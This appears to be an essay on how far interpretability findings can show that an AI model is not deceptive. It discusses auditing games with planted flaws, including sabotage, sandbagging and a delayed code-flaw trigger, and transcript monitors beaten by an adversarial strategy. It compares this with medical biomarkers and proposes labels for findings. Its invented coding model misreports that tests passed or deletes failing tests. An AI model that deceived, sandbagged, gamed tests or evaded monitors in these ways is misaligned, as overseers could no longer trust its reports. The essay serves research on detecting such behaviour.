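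Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. When that reasoning contains a plan to mislead someone, researchers can label the answer deceptive with little doubt, and Smith and colleagues accept such labels as sound for current models. But this method labels every deceptive answer without a written plan as honest, so a detector that only recognises talk of deceiving people could get an excellent score. More capable models may be able to plan a deception without writing it down, or may write it in a form that monitors can't read. The detector would then miss the deception that is hardest to catch by other means.

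Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about testing detectors on deception that occurs during real work, particularly by models that act as well as talk. If a coding agent reports that it ran the tests and the log shows that it didn't, the mismatch between its words and actions is better evidence of deception than two conflicting statements. But real incidents have more competing explanations than staged ones. In November 2025, the researchers also thought it quite possible that models didn't yet deceive strategically in natural settings. Anthropic later reported concealment by early versions of Mythos Preview, which is the kind of natural case that detector tests need. Such cases are rare, though, and much of the evidence for the Mythos Preview ones came from the model's visible text, so they have the same bias as labels from written reasoning.

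A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones without further training. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, and training on simple cases has sometimes been enough elsewhere in machine learning. But without labelled examples of strategic lies, nobody could tell whether the detector worked on them, and a developer would want to know that before doing something as disruptive as pausing a deployment.

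Such luck would require an internal pattern shared by old and new cases. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, where one piece moves and opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no component that represents discovered attacks, because each one emerges from its search for good moves. They don't think language models work quite this way. But if deception had no common cause inside a model, there would be no deception circuit to find, and the coverage calculation would be too optimistic, because it assumes that a mechanism exists somewhere in the model.

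### Tests on models with planted flaws

The remaining option is for researchers to create cases by training a model organism to have a known flaw, so that they know the right answer before the auditors start. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview summarises the exercises in which the company tested its auditing methods on such models. The report gives the total as four, but a footnote describes four earlier exercises besides the latest one.

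| Exercise | Models with a planted flaw | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-objective auditing game, 2025 | One Claude Haiku 3.5, trained to be subtly misaligned | Human investigators found the behaviour and traced its cause |
| Automated auditing of quirks | Claude Sonnet 3.5, with instructions to show one of ten quirks | The automated audit found seven of the ten |
| Misalignment from realistic training | Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than their baselines |
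| Overt saboteurs | Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to undermine Anthropic but not to hide it | A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models |
| External memory, the latest | One model, trained to add flaws to code only after several sessions with the same memory file | The audit missed it |

One previous auditing exercise had three misses in ten, so Anthropic's statement that auditing detected the misaligned models in all the previous exercises is true only if that exercise counts as a success. One of the missed models quietly held back on research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability, and Anthropic says this failure is relevant to the risks in its report.

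The audits found 15 of the 19 flaws, or 79%. That number should not go into the formula, because the exercises used different models and methods, and Anthropic's summary gives no separate detection rate for interpretability tools. Barez and colleagues report that tools which answer questions about activations have not yet clearly helped automated investigators. Even the exercise with ten quirks is too small to estimate s precisely. Its seven detections are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, so a clean result could lower a 10% suspicion to anywhere from 0.8% to 7%.

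False alarms are a problem in the exercise with realistic training. A brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four misaligned models, enough to start a major investigation. It also found concerning behaviour in all four baseline models, though less of it. Anthropic attributes the baselines' behaviour to how it trained them.

The audit missed the external-memory model's misbehaviour because it never produced the conditions that triggered it. Anthropic had chosen behaviour that would be hard for an audit to detect, but hadn't trained the model to deny or disguise what it was doing. Anthropic considers the result consistent with its own warning that audits may miss behaviour that is rare or absent in the situations they cover. It adds that its current internal use doesn't trigger the behaviour either, so a real model with this flaw would do no harm until something changed,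 such as the introduction of a new tool. That is reasonable for a judgement about today's risk, but a clean audit can stop being valid when people use the model differently.

Anthropic has more detailed numbers for the monitors that check its staff's use of Mythos Preview. The monitors are other Claude models that read transcripts, not activations, but their results show how much measured sensitivity depends on the test set. One monitor flagged 100% of one set of synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour and 87% of a harder set. It flagged 63% of the harder set when the researchers put 200,000 tokens of harmless text in front of the cases, and about 0% against the best attack strategy that a tester from METR devised. All of these are correct measurements of s, and the right one to use depends on what a deceptive model would do.

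### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

Smith and colleagues initially hoped that model organisms would solve the labelling problem, but changed their minds. Standard fine-tuning rewards a model for producing certain outputs, so a model trained to lie may acquire a reflex without anything like an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues raise this concern about the best-known example, the "sleeper agents", which researchers trained to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appeared. Later work detected the misbehaviour from the models' activations, which Barez and colleagues cite as a demonstration that examining a model's internals is useful. Smith and colleagues consider it an open question whether such models are deceiving anyone. If the models are only responding to a trigger, a probe that detects them may miss a model that deceives in pursuit of a goal.

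Another technique is to train a model on invented documents to give it a false belief, and then train it to lie about that belief. The belief doesn't always take hold, especially if it's implausible, and once the model has learned to hide it, researchers can't confirm it by asking. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman may write differently for that user even if it won't admit to the belief.

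Natural flaws, unlike most planted ones, have also survived training that could have removed them. Anthropic argues that misaligned behaviour that survives training is more likely to be careful or covert, because training would have penalised open misbehaviour. Of Anthropic's major exercises, only the hidden-objective game used a model that the researchers had worked extensively to make hard to catch, and that model was small. The detection rates from the other exercises therefore probably overstate how often researchers would catch the kind of deception that people worry about most.

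The flaws in the four versions of Sonnet 4 are probably the closest to natural ones, because Anthropic produced these models with realistic variants of its normal training. Anthropic also reports that small changes to that training don't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. This finding is a reason to start with a lower p, but it has no bearing on s. Anthropic gives it limited weight because Mythos Preview is much more capable than the models in that study.

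### When clean results add up

Finding nothing is good evidence of absence when the search would very probably have found the thing. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a coding model deletes test files without permission. Researchers hide 100 such deletions in the logs of past sessions, and their tool finds 95. They then run it on every session and find nothing. If they had estimated a 10% chance that those sessions contained such deletions, the chance is now about 0.6%. They can test the tool this way because a deletion leaves a record and nobody disputes what counts as a deletion.

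Defenders of interpretability evidence can also reply that developers don't rely on one test. If three tests each have s = 50% and f = 5%, and their errors are independent, a deceptive model passes all three with a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%. If all three find no deception, the probability that the model is deceptive falls from 10% to 1.6%, nearly as low as after the same result from one test with a sensitivity of 90%.

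Several clean results are much stronger evidence if the tests fail independently. Suppose that 40% of the possible kinds of deception are invisible to all three tests, and that each test catches five sixths of the rest. Each test still has a sensitivity of 50% (0.6 × 5/6), but the chance that all three miss deception is now 0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)³, or about 40%. One clean result lowers the probability of deception to 5.5%, and three lower it only to 5.0%. More tests of this kind can't do much better, because even perfect detection of the other 60% would leave the probability at 4.3%.

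Mahran proves that adding a monitor to a group lets the group tell more situations apart only if the new monitor can distinguish two situations that none of the others can. In Mahran's example, a judge marks worked solutions by looking only at the final answer. A second judge who does the same adds nothing, however carefully they read, but one who looks only at the reasoning lets the pair distinguish a sound solution from a flawed one with the same answer. Unlike Mahran's monitors, real ones make random errors, so repeating a test has some value, but repetition won't reveal a difference that the test can't detect.

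Anthropic describes the sources behind its risk assessment as "often independent", and evidence from real use by staff does differ usefully from evidence from staged audits. The white-box tools have much more in common, because the autoencoder, the verbalizer and the steering vectors all work on activations from early versions of one model. All three could miss a deceptive tendency that the test scenarios never bring out. Claude models also did much of the grading and monitoring, and might overlook the same things. To check for that, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling and other methods that didn't rely on a model's scores, and they saw few important misses.

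The external-memory model shows how a different kind of evidence can reveal a flaw that an audit misses. Its flaw never showed up in the audit, so applying a second tool to the same transcripts would have revealed no misbehaviour. But Anthropic's monitors detect the harmful behaviour when it occurs, and its tools for checking training data detect the data that produced it. Checking training data won't always help, because Anthropic lists some ways a model could become misaligned that leave nothing detectable in the later stages of training.

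A developer could measure the overlap by running all its tests on the same set of planted flaws and counting the flaws that every test misses. In the example with the shared blind spot, about 40% of the flaws would escape all three tests. The developer could not calculate that figure from the three sensitivities of 50% alone.

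## How medical biomarkers come to be used beyond their evidence

AI developers mostly decide for themselves what claims their interpretability tools can support. In medicine, the US FDA has a formal procedure for deciding what a biomarker may be used for in drug development. Doctors, companies and researchers have still relied on biomarkers for untested purposes, and some patients died as a result.

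### How a biomarker qualifies

Analytical validation comes first and checks the measurement itself. A laboratory might measure a protein in the same blood sample on different days and machines to see whether the results match. Clinical validation then checks whether the protein level is related to something about the patient, such as a disease or the risk of a heart attack, because a test could measure the protein precisely even if its level were unrelated to the patient's health.

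FDA's 2018 draft guidance, *Biomarker Qualification*, defines qualification as a determination that people can rely on a biomarker to have "a specific interpretation and application" within a stated context of use. *Qualification to regulators is what validation means to scientists*, an online essay, argues that no biomarker is good independent of its use, and criticizes most biomedical researchers for looking for new biomarkers without thinking about the decision a biomarker is meant to inform.

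To qualify a biomarker, an applicant sends the FDA a letter of intent, then a plan for gathering evidence, and finally the evidence. Each application covers a single context of use. The applicant must explain why drug developers need the biomarker, what would happen if it were wrong, and what could limit the damage. A safety biomarker that misses early signs of poisoning puts trial participants at risk, but less so if doctors also keep using the standard tests. Once the FDA has qualified a biomarker, any company can use it within the stated context without justifying that use again.

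The amount of evidence depends on the harm that a wrong answer would do. The FNIH Biomarkers Consortium's *Framework for Defining Evidentiary Criteria for Biomarker Qualification* (2016), which informed the FDA's draft, gives these examples:

| Use of the biomarker in a drug trial | What a wrong biomarker would cost | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading patients with and without the marker evenly across the treatment groups | Usually only the price of the test | Minimal |
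| Choosing patients who are more likely to benefit or to have the event under study | Possibly a failed trial | Moderate |
| Standing in for the outcome that patients care about | Approval of a drug that doesn't work, or rejection of one that does | High |

A biomarker in the last row is a surrogate endpoint. The consortium also asks for more evidence for broader claims. A claim that a drug is safe for one part of the kidney needs less evidence than a claim that it's safe for the whole kidney, which needs less than a claim that it's safe for the patient.

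The FDA gives the example of a biomarker that measures the body's response to a drug and moves from a limited context of use to an expanded one. The agency might first qualify it for choosing a dose. Companies would then use it in their trials, and the results could eventually support using it as an endpoint. Its success at choosing doses would not be enough by itself to justify that use. The drug development consultant Chris Leptak likewise said, at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Regulatory Decision Making* (2023), that a biomarker that suits one study may not suit another.

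Expanding a biomarker's qualified use is harder in practice. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) says that applicants get little guidance on how to request a wider context and may have to repeat much of the process. Of the 61 biomarker projects that had entered the programme by July 2025, the FDA had qualified eight, and about half hadn't got past the letter of intent. For surrogate endpoints, applicants took a median of 47 months after the FDA's response to that letter just to submit their plan. Many members of the working group behind the paper come from drug companies, which would benefit from an easier route, but the delays are serious. A company can avoid them by persuading the FDA to accept a biomarker for one drug, although other companies then can't count on the FDA accepting it for theirs.

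### Off-label use is a narrower idea

Strictly, off-label use means using an approved product outside its labelling, as when a doctor prescribes a drug for a disease the FDA didn't approve it for. American doctors may generally do this. Not every reuse of a biomarker is off-label in this sense.

A commercial blood test has labelling, so using it for a purpose the labelling doesn't cover can be called "off-label" in the strict sense. An interpretability finding is more like an irregular heartbeat, which isn't a product and has no labelling, so nobody breaks a rule by giving it a new meaning.

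### Irregular heartbeats as a stand-in for survival

Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) notes that these beats are a risk factor for death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. The beats helped identify patients at risk, but treating them made sense only if suppressing them also reduced the risk, which nobody had shown.

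*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of how the new use took hold. Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the idea that extra beats lead to sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment. The FDA and drug companies then held a conference on what evidence the drugs would need for approval. Most of the speakers favoured suppression of extra beats as the endpoint, which was much cheaper to study than deaths. The FDA agreed, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppression didn't guarantee a benefit to patients. Companies later promoted the drugs through seminars, reprints and repeated publication of the same study. Leefmann assumes for the sake of argument that Holman's account is correct, so the details of who persuaded whom call for some caution.

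The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether the drugs saved lives. Researchers first gave patients the drugs openly to find those whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, the effect on which the drugs had been approved. They then randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo.

The organisers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) summarises the final count. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

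The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), the organisers changed the entry rules to recruit patients at higher risk of serious rhythm problems. They stopped the moricizine part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) advises against encainide and flecainide for heart attack survivors whose extra beats cause few or no symptoms, even though the drugs may suppress those beats.

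Doctors then applied the correction beyond its evidence as well. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the trial justified a warning for patients like those in it. Most of these patients had joined within 30 days of a heart attack, only about a fifth had a heart that pumped normally, and more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. But guideline writers extended the warning to related drugs and to other conditions, such as thickened heart muscle, without relevant data, as *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* also reports.

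Newer studies of flecainide give mixed results. In one, patients with stable coronary disease who took it had a three-year death rate of 9.1%, against 19.3% for similar patients on another class of drug. In another, patients with obstructed arteries did worse on flecainide and related drugs than on an alternative. In both studies, doctors chose each patient's treatment rather than assigning it at random, and Karakasis and colleagues regard such data as a source of hypotheses rather than a reason to change practice. Context-of-use creep can therefore make people too cautious as well as too confident, though the harm from excessive caution is much harder to see.

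### HDL cholesterol as a drug target

People with more HDL cholesterol, the so-called good cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. Drug companies hoped that raising HDL would prevent heart attacks. The online essay on qualification uses HDL as an example of a biomarker that is great for assessing risk but not for judging whether a treatment works.

Pfizer developed torcetrapib, which blocks a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL. Unlike the companies behind the heartbeat drugs, Pfizer tested whether raising HDL this way improved patients' outcomes before it sold the drug. The trial had 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease, all of whom took a statin, and about half of whom also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72%, and LDL, the harmful kind, had fallen by 25%. Although both measures improved, 93 patients in that group died,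 compared with 59 in the other, and the risk of a major cardiovascular event was 25% higher. Pfizer abandoned the drug in December 2006, and Barter and colleagues published the results in 2007.

Torcetrapib's failure doesn't prove that raising HDL is useless. The drug also raised blood pressure, and side effects like that could have hidden a benefit. Two studies from 2012 provided better evidence. In one, a similar drug, dalcetrapib, raised HDL by about 30% without much effect on blood pressure, but didn't prevent heart attacks. In the other, Voight and colleagues studied people with an inherited gene variant that gives them more HDL. If HDL itself protected the heart, these people should have had about 13% fewer heart attacks, but they had about as many as everyone else.

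The original finding still holds, and doctors still use HDL to estimate risk. The mistake was to assume that raising HDL would lower risk because the two were associated. An engineer makes the same mistake by changing a layer of a model to alter its refusals just because a probe can predict refusals from that layer.

### PSA from monitoring to screening

Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein that the prostate releases into the blood. In 1986 the FDA approved a PSA test for monitoring men who already had prostate cancer. The test works well for this because PSA should be close to zero after a man's prostate is removed, and a rise then strongly suggests that the cancer has come back.

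Urologists soon began to use the PSA test on healthy men. In 1991 Catalona and colleagues reported on 1,653 of them. Among those with moderately raised PSA who had a biopsy, only about one in five had cancer, because infections and harmless enlargement of the prostate also raise PSA. Many prostate cancers also grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, so even a correct result can lead to surgery that leaves a man incontinent for no benefit. In 1994 the FDA approved PSA testing, together with a physical examination, to help detect cancer in men aged 50 and over. Screening had been an off-label use until then, and it became an approved one before anyone knew whether it saved lives.

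Two large trials of PSA screening reported results in March 2009 and seemed to disagree. In the European trial, with about 162,000 men aged 55 to 69, screening reduced deaths from prostate cancer by 20% over nine years. To prevent one death, doctors had to offer screening to 1,410 men and treat 48 extra cancers. In the American trial, with about 77,000 men, 50 men in the screening group and 44 in the control group had died of prostate cancer after seven years. But screening had spread so widely that about half of the American control group were having PSA tests by the sixth year, which made it hard to compare screened men with unscreened ones.

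In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against PSA tests for healthy men. In 2018 it changed its advice for men aged 55 to 69, leaving the decision to each man. The European researchers reported in 2025 that, after 23 years, screening had prevented one death for every 456 men invited. So PSA screening has some benefit, and the people who adopted it early were partly right. But their evidence came from men with cancer, so they couldn't have known how many healthy men would benefit or be harmed.

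### The Duke gene-expression signatures

In 2006 researchers at Duke University published what they called genomic signatures, patterns of gene activity that appeared to predict which chemotherapy drug would work on a tumour. They had derived the patterns from cancer cells grown in laboratories. From 2007 the same researchers used such signatures to help choose drugs for patients with lung or breast cancer in three trials run by the university.

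Two statisticians at another cancer centre, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, exposed the problem by trying and failing to reproduce the published results, rather than by counting deaths. In 2009 they reported that some lists of genes were off by one row, so that each gene had its neighbour's name. They also reported that the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" appeared to be swapped for some drugs, an error that could steer a patient towards the drug least likely to help.

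Duke suspended the trials that autumn, restarted them a few months later after an outside review, and closed them for good in 2010. More than 100 patients had enrolled. The researchers retracted the main paper, and a federal investigation later concluded that one of them had committed research misconduct.

In this case, unlike the others, the signatures were unsound even as laboratory findings. A better rule about contexts of use wouldn't have fixed the data, but it would have delayed the trials until someone outside the team had checked the signatures, and they failed that check.

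*Evolution of Translational Omics*, the Institute of Medicine committee's 2012 report on the affair, sets out the order in which a test should be developed and validated. Researchers should first finalize every detail of the calculation, confirm it on samples not used in its discovery, and make their data and code available. A certified clinical laboratory should then validate the test. Only then should anyone use it to choose treatment, and only within a trial. Researchers should also consult the FDA before such a trial. The requirement to finalize the calculation matters most for interpretability, because a team that can still adjust its features, thresholds or labels is still exploring.

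### Bone density, a reuse that later evidence supported

Doctors have used bone density to diagnose osteoporosis since the 1980s. Researchers also used it in drug trials as a stand-in for fractures, until a trial discredited the practice by showing that fluoride made bones denser but didn't prevent fractures. *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, a history from the US think tank IFP, explains that fluoride changed the bone's chemistry and made it more brittle.

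In 2013 a group of academics set out to test whether the drugs that raised bone density most also prevented the most fractures. They pooled data on more than 150,000 people from 50 randomised trials that had recorded both. For fractures of the spine and for other fractures, at least one measure of density had an R² above 0.65, meaning that it accounted for more than 65% of the differences between trials in how well the treatments prevented fractures. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the relationship holds for trials with varied designs and for drugs that work in different ways, which had been in doubt after fluoride.

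The FDA (2025) qualified the biomarker on 19 December for late-stage trials of treatments for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fractures. The biomarker is the percentage change in hip bone density after 24 months. The qualification doesn't cover men, younger women or shorter trials.

The evidence had existed for years, but it was split among many companies, and collecting it took longer than analysing it. The project cost about $2 million, while a single trial that counts fractures often costs more than $500 million. IFP blames the delay partly on incentives, since a few organisations pay to validate a biomarker that everyone can then use. AI developers have a similar reason to let someone else measure what a detector misses.

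### How far the comparison with AI holds

Interpretability findings are most like medical biomarkers when a measurement keeps its name but is used to answer a different question. An extra heartbeat looked the same on a monitor whether a doctor used it to spot a patient in danger or to judge a drug, and a PSA result is reported the same way for a cancer patient and a healthy man. A sentence such as "the deception feature was inactive" can be reused just as easily to answer a question that the original study didn't test.

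The drugs in CAST suppressed the warning sign but left patients in more danger. A developer would make the same mistake if it steered or trained a model until its deception feature stopped activating and then counted that as evidence of honesty.

One reason to doubt the comparison is that researchers can eventually detect a medical error by counting deaths, whereas a model that deceives people successfully leaves nothing obvious to count. This difference is easy to exaggerate. Outside the trial, a doctor whose patient died while taking flecainide had little reason to suspect the drug, because people who have had heart attacks often die. The extra deaths became visible only when researchers compared the patients with a placebo group. AI developers can run controlled experiments too, far more cheaply and without risking patients' lives, but they lack a supply of known deceptive models that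 resemble the ones people worry about.

Human biology also changes much more slowly than AI models do. The bone density researchers could combine trials from different decades because human bones changed little over that time. Anthropic published the system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 nine days apart. A process in which applicants need 47 months to write a plan would be useless for models that change this quickly.

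When a laboratory adopts a new technology for measuring the same biomarker, Friends of Cancer Research suggests that it may need to repeat the analytical validation but can keep the clinical evidence. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* likewise asks the FDA to clarify what "bridging" evidence should connect old and new methods. The clinical evidence can carry over because the patient stays the same and only the instrument changes. When an AI model is replaced, the probe that measures it may change too, because it usually needs retraining.

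Interpretability has no equivalent of the regulator that rules on biomarker qualification in medicine. In the Mythos Preview documents, the company that made the measurements also decided what they could support. But a regulator doesn't always prevent a biomarker from being used beyond its evidence, and the FDA approved drugs on the grounds that they suppressed irregular heartbeats. None of the four troubled cases went through biomarker qualification, which the agency didn't offer until 2007 and which remains optional. Even with bone density, the FDA let one company bypass the process in July 2025 and use it as the endpoint of a late-stage trial, five months before the general decision. The public record is probably the more useful part of the system, because once the FDA has qualified a biomarker, anyone can look up the exact use that the evidence supports.

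The last difference is that a biomarker doesn't adapt to being measured. Wanting to avoid a biopsy doesn't lower a man's PSA. But a language model can learn to get past a monitor, as in the experiment with loan applicants, and clean results would then become more common as the monitor became less useful.

Medicine has a weaker version of this problem, because drug developers adapt to a marker even though the proteins being measured don't. Companies chose the heart rhythm drugs and torcetrapib largely because these drugs moved a marker in the right direction, and choosing this way will sometimes favor a drug that moves the marker without helping the patient. An AI developer that keeps whichever version of a model has the least active deception feature is selecting in the same way, whether or not the model has any information about the detector.

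## What a label on an interpretability finding should say

AI developers have no public record of interpretability findings equivalent to the FDA's, and Barez and colleagues report that the field still lacks established reporting practices. A developer could start by publishing each finding with a label, a short structured statement of what the finding supports. Researchers have proposed templates for similar purposes, each of which would help readers notice some kinds of drift but not all.

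### What existing templates record

In *Evaluating Explainability*, four FDA researchers (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) propose a card for tools that explain the output of medical AI. Developers would use it to describe the method, its limitations, how they validated it, and its context of use, which covers who will read the explanation, for what task and with which model. They would also report the method's consistency (whether the explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly), plausibility (whether it matches what an expert would point to), fidelity (whether it reflects what the model used) and usefulness (whether it helps people do the task).

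The researchers tried the card on two methods that produce heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image behind a model's output. They used 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion in a known position. The heatmaps changed noticeably when they rotated an image or lowered the simulated X-ray dose, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. They didn't measure usefulness, which would take a study with doctors. They also set no pass marks, because they think each application needs its own.

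Distinguishing plausibility from fidelity is a good idea in interpretability too. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed model that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlighted this information would look wrong to a doctor but be faithful to the model. The label "deception" on a feature can have the opposite fault, sounding right even though the model doesn't use the feature to deceive anyone.

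This card would let a reader notice when someone had moved a method to a new task or model. But it has no field for the decision a result informed, so a release committee could still rely on a result that researchers had used only to choose what to read. It also has no field for how many cases a method misses.

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) presents a card for documenting the metrics that researchers use to score explanations in explainable AI (XAI). The card has fields for the property a metric is supposed to measure, its assumptions, its known failures and the contexts where nobody should use it. The most original field is "gaming risk", where authors describe how a method could score well without being better.

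The worked example is a metric for which researchers remove the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important and track how the model's confidence falls. An explanation could score well for the wrong reason, because removing the parts it marks might lower confidence only by making the input look unnatural. Faithfulness scores for circuits have much the same weakness. The example also appears to contain a mistake. The metric is normally the area under the curve of falling confidence, so a good explanation should get a low score, but a high score is marked as good on the filled-in card. Even specialists can fill in a label wrongly, so it helps to state what a good result would look like.

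This card would carry a warning that a score called "faithfulness" may come from a technical proxy rather than a study of people. But authors write the card once, when they introduce the metric, so it can't include later findings made with that metric.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a one-page card for reporting AI tests in general. Each card lists a model's benchmark scores with the metric and prompting method, its safety tests, and any outside risk assessment of the tested version. The example card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, has "N.A" in every safety field, which makes the missing safety evidence obvious. The paper also proposes that developers publish a procedure for challenging a claim, with a team responsible for replying.

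*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a working database of about 102,000 results from 5,816 models, with each score traced to exactly what was measured. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH refers to its accuracy on the advanced part of one benchmark, MATH-500, in one company's collection of results. A similar trace for the Mythos Preview system card would have shown that "29% of transcripts" was a share of conversations, not of whole audits. Readers have few other ways to catch such errors, because only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

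Both proposals would help readers notice when the model version or test has changed. Reuel and colleagues also include an optional field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained or has been superseded. Their framework includes an evaluation's goals, but a goal isn't a list of the decisions the result can support.

The template that handles decisions best comes from drug development. In *A European Bioanalysis Forum recommendation for requiring a context-of-use statement*, Cowan, Kunz and colleagues (2024) say that whoever requests a biomarker measurement should first write down what the measurement is for, even in early exploratory screening. The statement must cover at least the biomarker's identity, category, purpose, normal level and variability, the change the requester expects, and the decisions the measurement will affect. In one example, healthy volunteers have less than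 1 micromole per litre of a liver failure biomarker in their blood, and trial participants with more than 2 have to stop taking the drug.

The forum's fill-in sentence also has a slot for whether the biomarker is "exploratory", "potential valid" or "known valid". The answers affect how much testing a laboratory does. In two case studies that looked similar at first, the laboratory planned 15 test runs for the biomarker with more at stake and five for the other.

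The requester writes the statement, so the person who will make the decision has to describe that decision before anyone chooses a test. If AI developers did the same, a release committee would tell its researchers what it wanted to decide before they looked for features. But the statement mainly specifies what a laboratory should measure and how well. It has no required field for cases the finished test missed, and someone who reads only the published result may never see the statement.

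### Labelling the tool, the result or the claim

Suppose researchers publish an autoencoder with the label "This is for finding transcripts to read, not for showing that a behaviour is absent." Another team applies it to Model A and writes in a system card, "The deception feature was inactive in 500 conversations", citing the autoencoder paper. Someone then writes in a risk report, "Interpretability work found no sign of deception", and cites the system card.

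The team dropped the label at the first of these citations, when it copied its own result from the paper into the system card. A reader of the risk report would have to follow two citations back to the paper to find the label. Even then, the reader wouldn't learn which version of Model A the team had tested, which conversations it had used, or how many lies the feature misses, because the people who built the autoencoder couldn't have known any of this.

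A label on an individual result can include those details, and a reader can find it by following one citation, but only if the citation points to that result. Anthropic's "further reassured" sentence refers to "relevant system cards", so a reader wouldn't know which label to look up.

A label on the claim appears where the person who might be misled will see it. Lin and Liu propose something similar for research papers. Authors would state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and list their assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they would give a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a finding that would count against it. They would also discuss how their conclusions would change if the assumption were wrong. For example, if disabling a component has no effect, the information may be spread across the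 model rather than absent from it.

However, this protocol applies only to causal claims, so authors can avoid it by wording a claim descriptively. For example, "The deception feature was inactive" would be exempt. Someone also has to rewrite the claim label for every new claim, and that person usually wants the reader to accept the claim.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that links each claim to the specific evidence and assumptions behind it, down to a single plot. If an assumption turned out to be false, the software would mark the claim as dubious and alert everyone who follows it. With such a link, a reader of section 6 of Anthropic's risk report could have gone straight to the caveat fourteen pages earlier. The software would need a community of users, which Lan and colleagues haven't built, and they warn that passing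 a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

It would probably be most practical to give each result a full label with a permanent identifier, and to include a short version in every claim that relies on the result. The short version would give the identifier, how often the test detects known cases, and the use the label supports. An author who wanted to use the result another way would have to supply the missing evidence.

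### The fields

The label's fields should address the ways a finding's meaning can drift as others cite it. A change of question is easiest to notice if the label states the original question in plain words. "Which sessions should we check?" is much harder to mistake for "Does the model deceive people?" than a feature name is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers state what they are explaining, under which assumptions and with how much uncertainty. It also acknowledges that its framework doesn't prevent someone from choosing a question so that their preferred explanation comes out best. A label should therefore also state whether the researchers fixed the question and the threshold for success before they saw the data.

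The setting needs separate fields for the model's version and the inputs, because either can change without the other. If the tool was built on an earlier version of the model than the one it was tested on, the label should give both versions.

The coverage field can use the careful wording that Barez and colleagues recommend. For sensitivity, the label has to describe the known cases and give a separate rate for each kind, along with the false-positive rate. A single percentage isn't enough, because sensitivity can depend heavily on the test set, as it did for Anthropic's monitor.

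A label should list the decisions a finding doesn't support as well as those it does, because people often assume that a decision is supported if the label doesn't rule it out. The list of unsupported decisions can't be complete, so it should contain the ones readers are most likely to base on the finding.

The last field is the event that ends the label's validity. An event is better than an expiry date, though less simple, because a developer may release a new model long before the date arrives. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) warns that a model in use and a separate model built to explain it can diverge unless changes to either trigger a review. An autoencoder can likewise diverge from the underlying model when developers train that model further.

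### A completed label

In this invented example, a company's staff use Model B to write code. The model sometimes reports that all the tests passed when some of the original tests would fail. Rerunning those tests takes an hour per session, so nobody can do it for every session. The team finds a feature that seems to be active during false reports, and uses it to choose which sessions to check.

| Field | Entry |
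|---|---|
| Identifier | B-2.1-017 |
| Question | In which sessions did Model B falsely report that all the original tests passed? |
| Status | Confirmatory for the detection rates below, because the team fixed the feature and the threshold before staging the sessions. Exploratory for anything else. |
| Model and version | Model B, version 2.1. The team trained the autoencoder on version 2.0. |
| Inputs | Staff sessions in Python, with instructions in English, up to 50,000 tokens long |
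| Coverage | One feature from one layer, read only while the model writes its final report; 10,000 sessions chosen at random from 40,000 |
| Sensitivity | In staged sessions, the monitor flagged 70 of 80 false reports where the failing tests were still in place (88%), and 8 of 40 where the model had deleted a failing test (20%). |
| False positives | 40 of 2,000 sessions with true reports (2%) |
| Result | The monitor flagged 196 sessions. The team reran the original tests for all 196 and found no false reports. |
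| Decisions supported | Which sessions to check by rerunning the tests |
| Uses not supported | Showing that Model B is honest; judging whether a false report was intentional; sessions with customers or in other programming languages; approving a release without other evidence; training Model B to keep the feature inactive |
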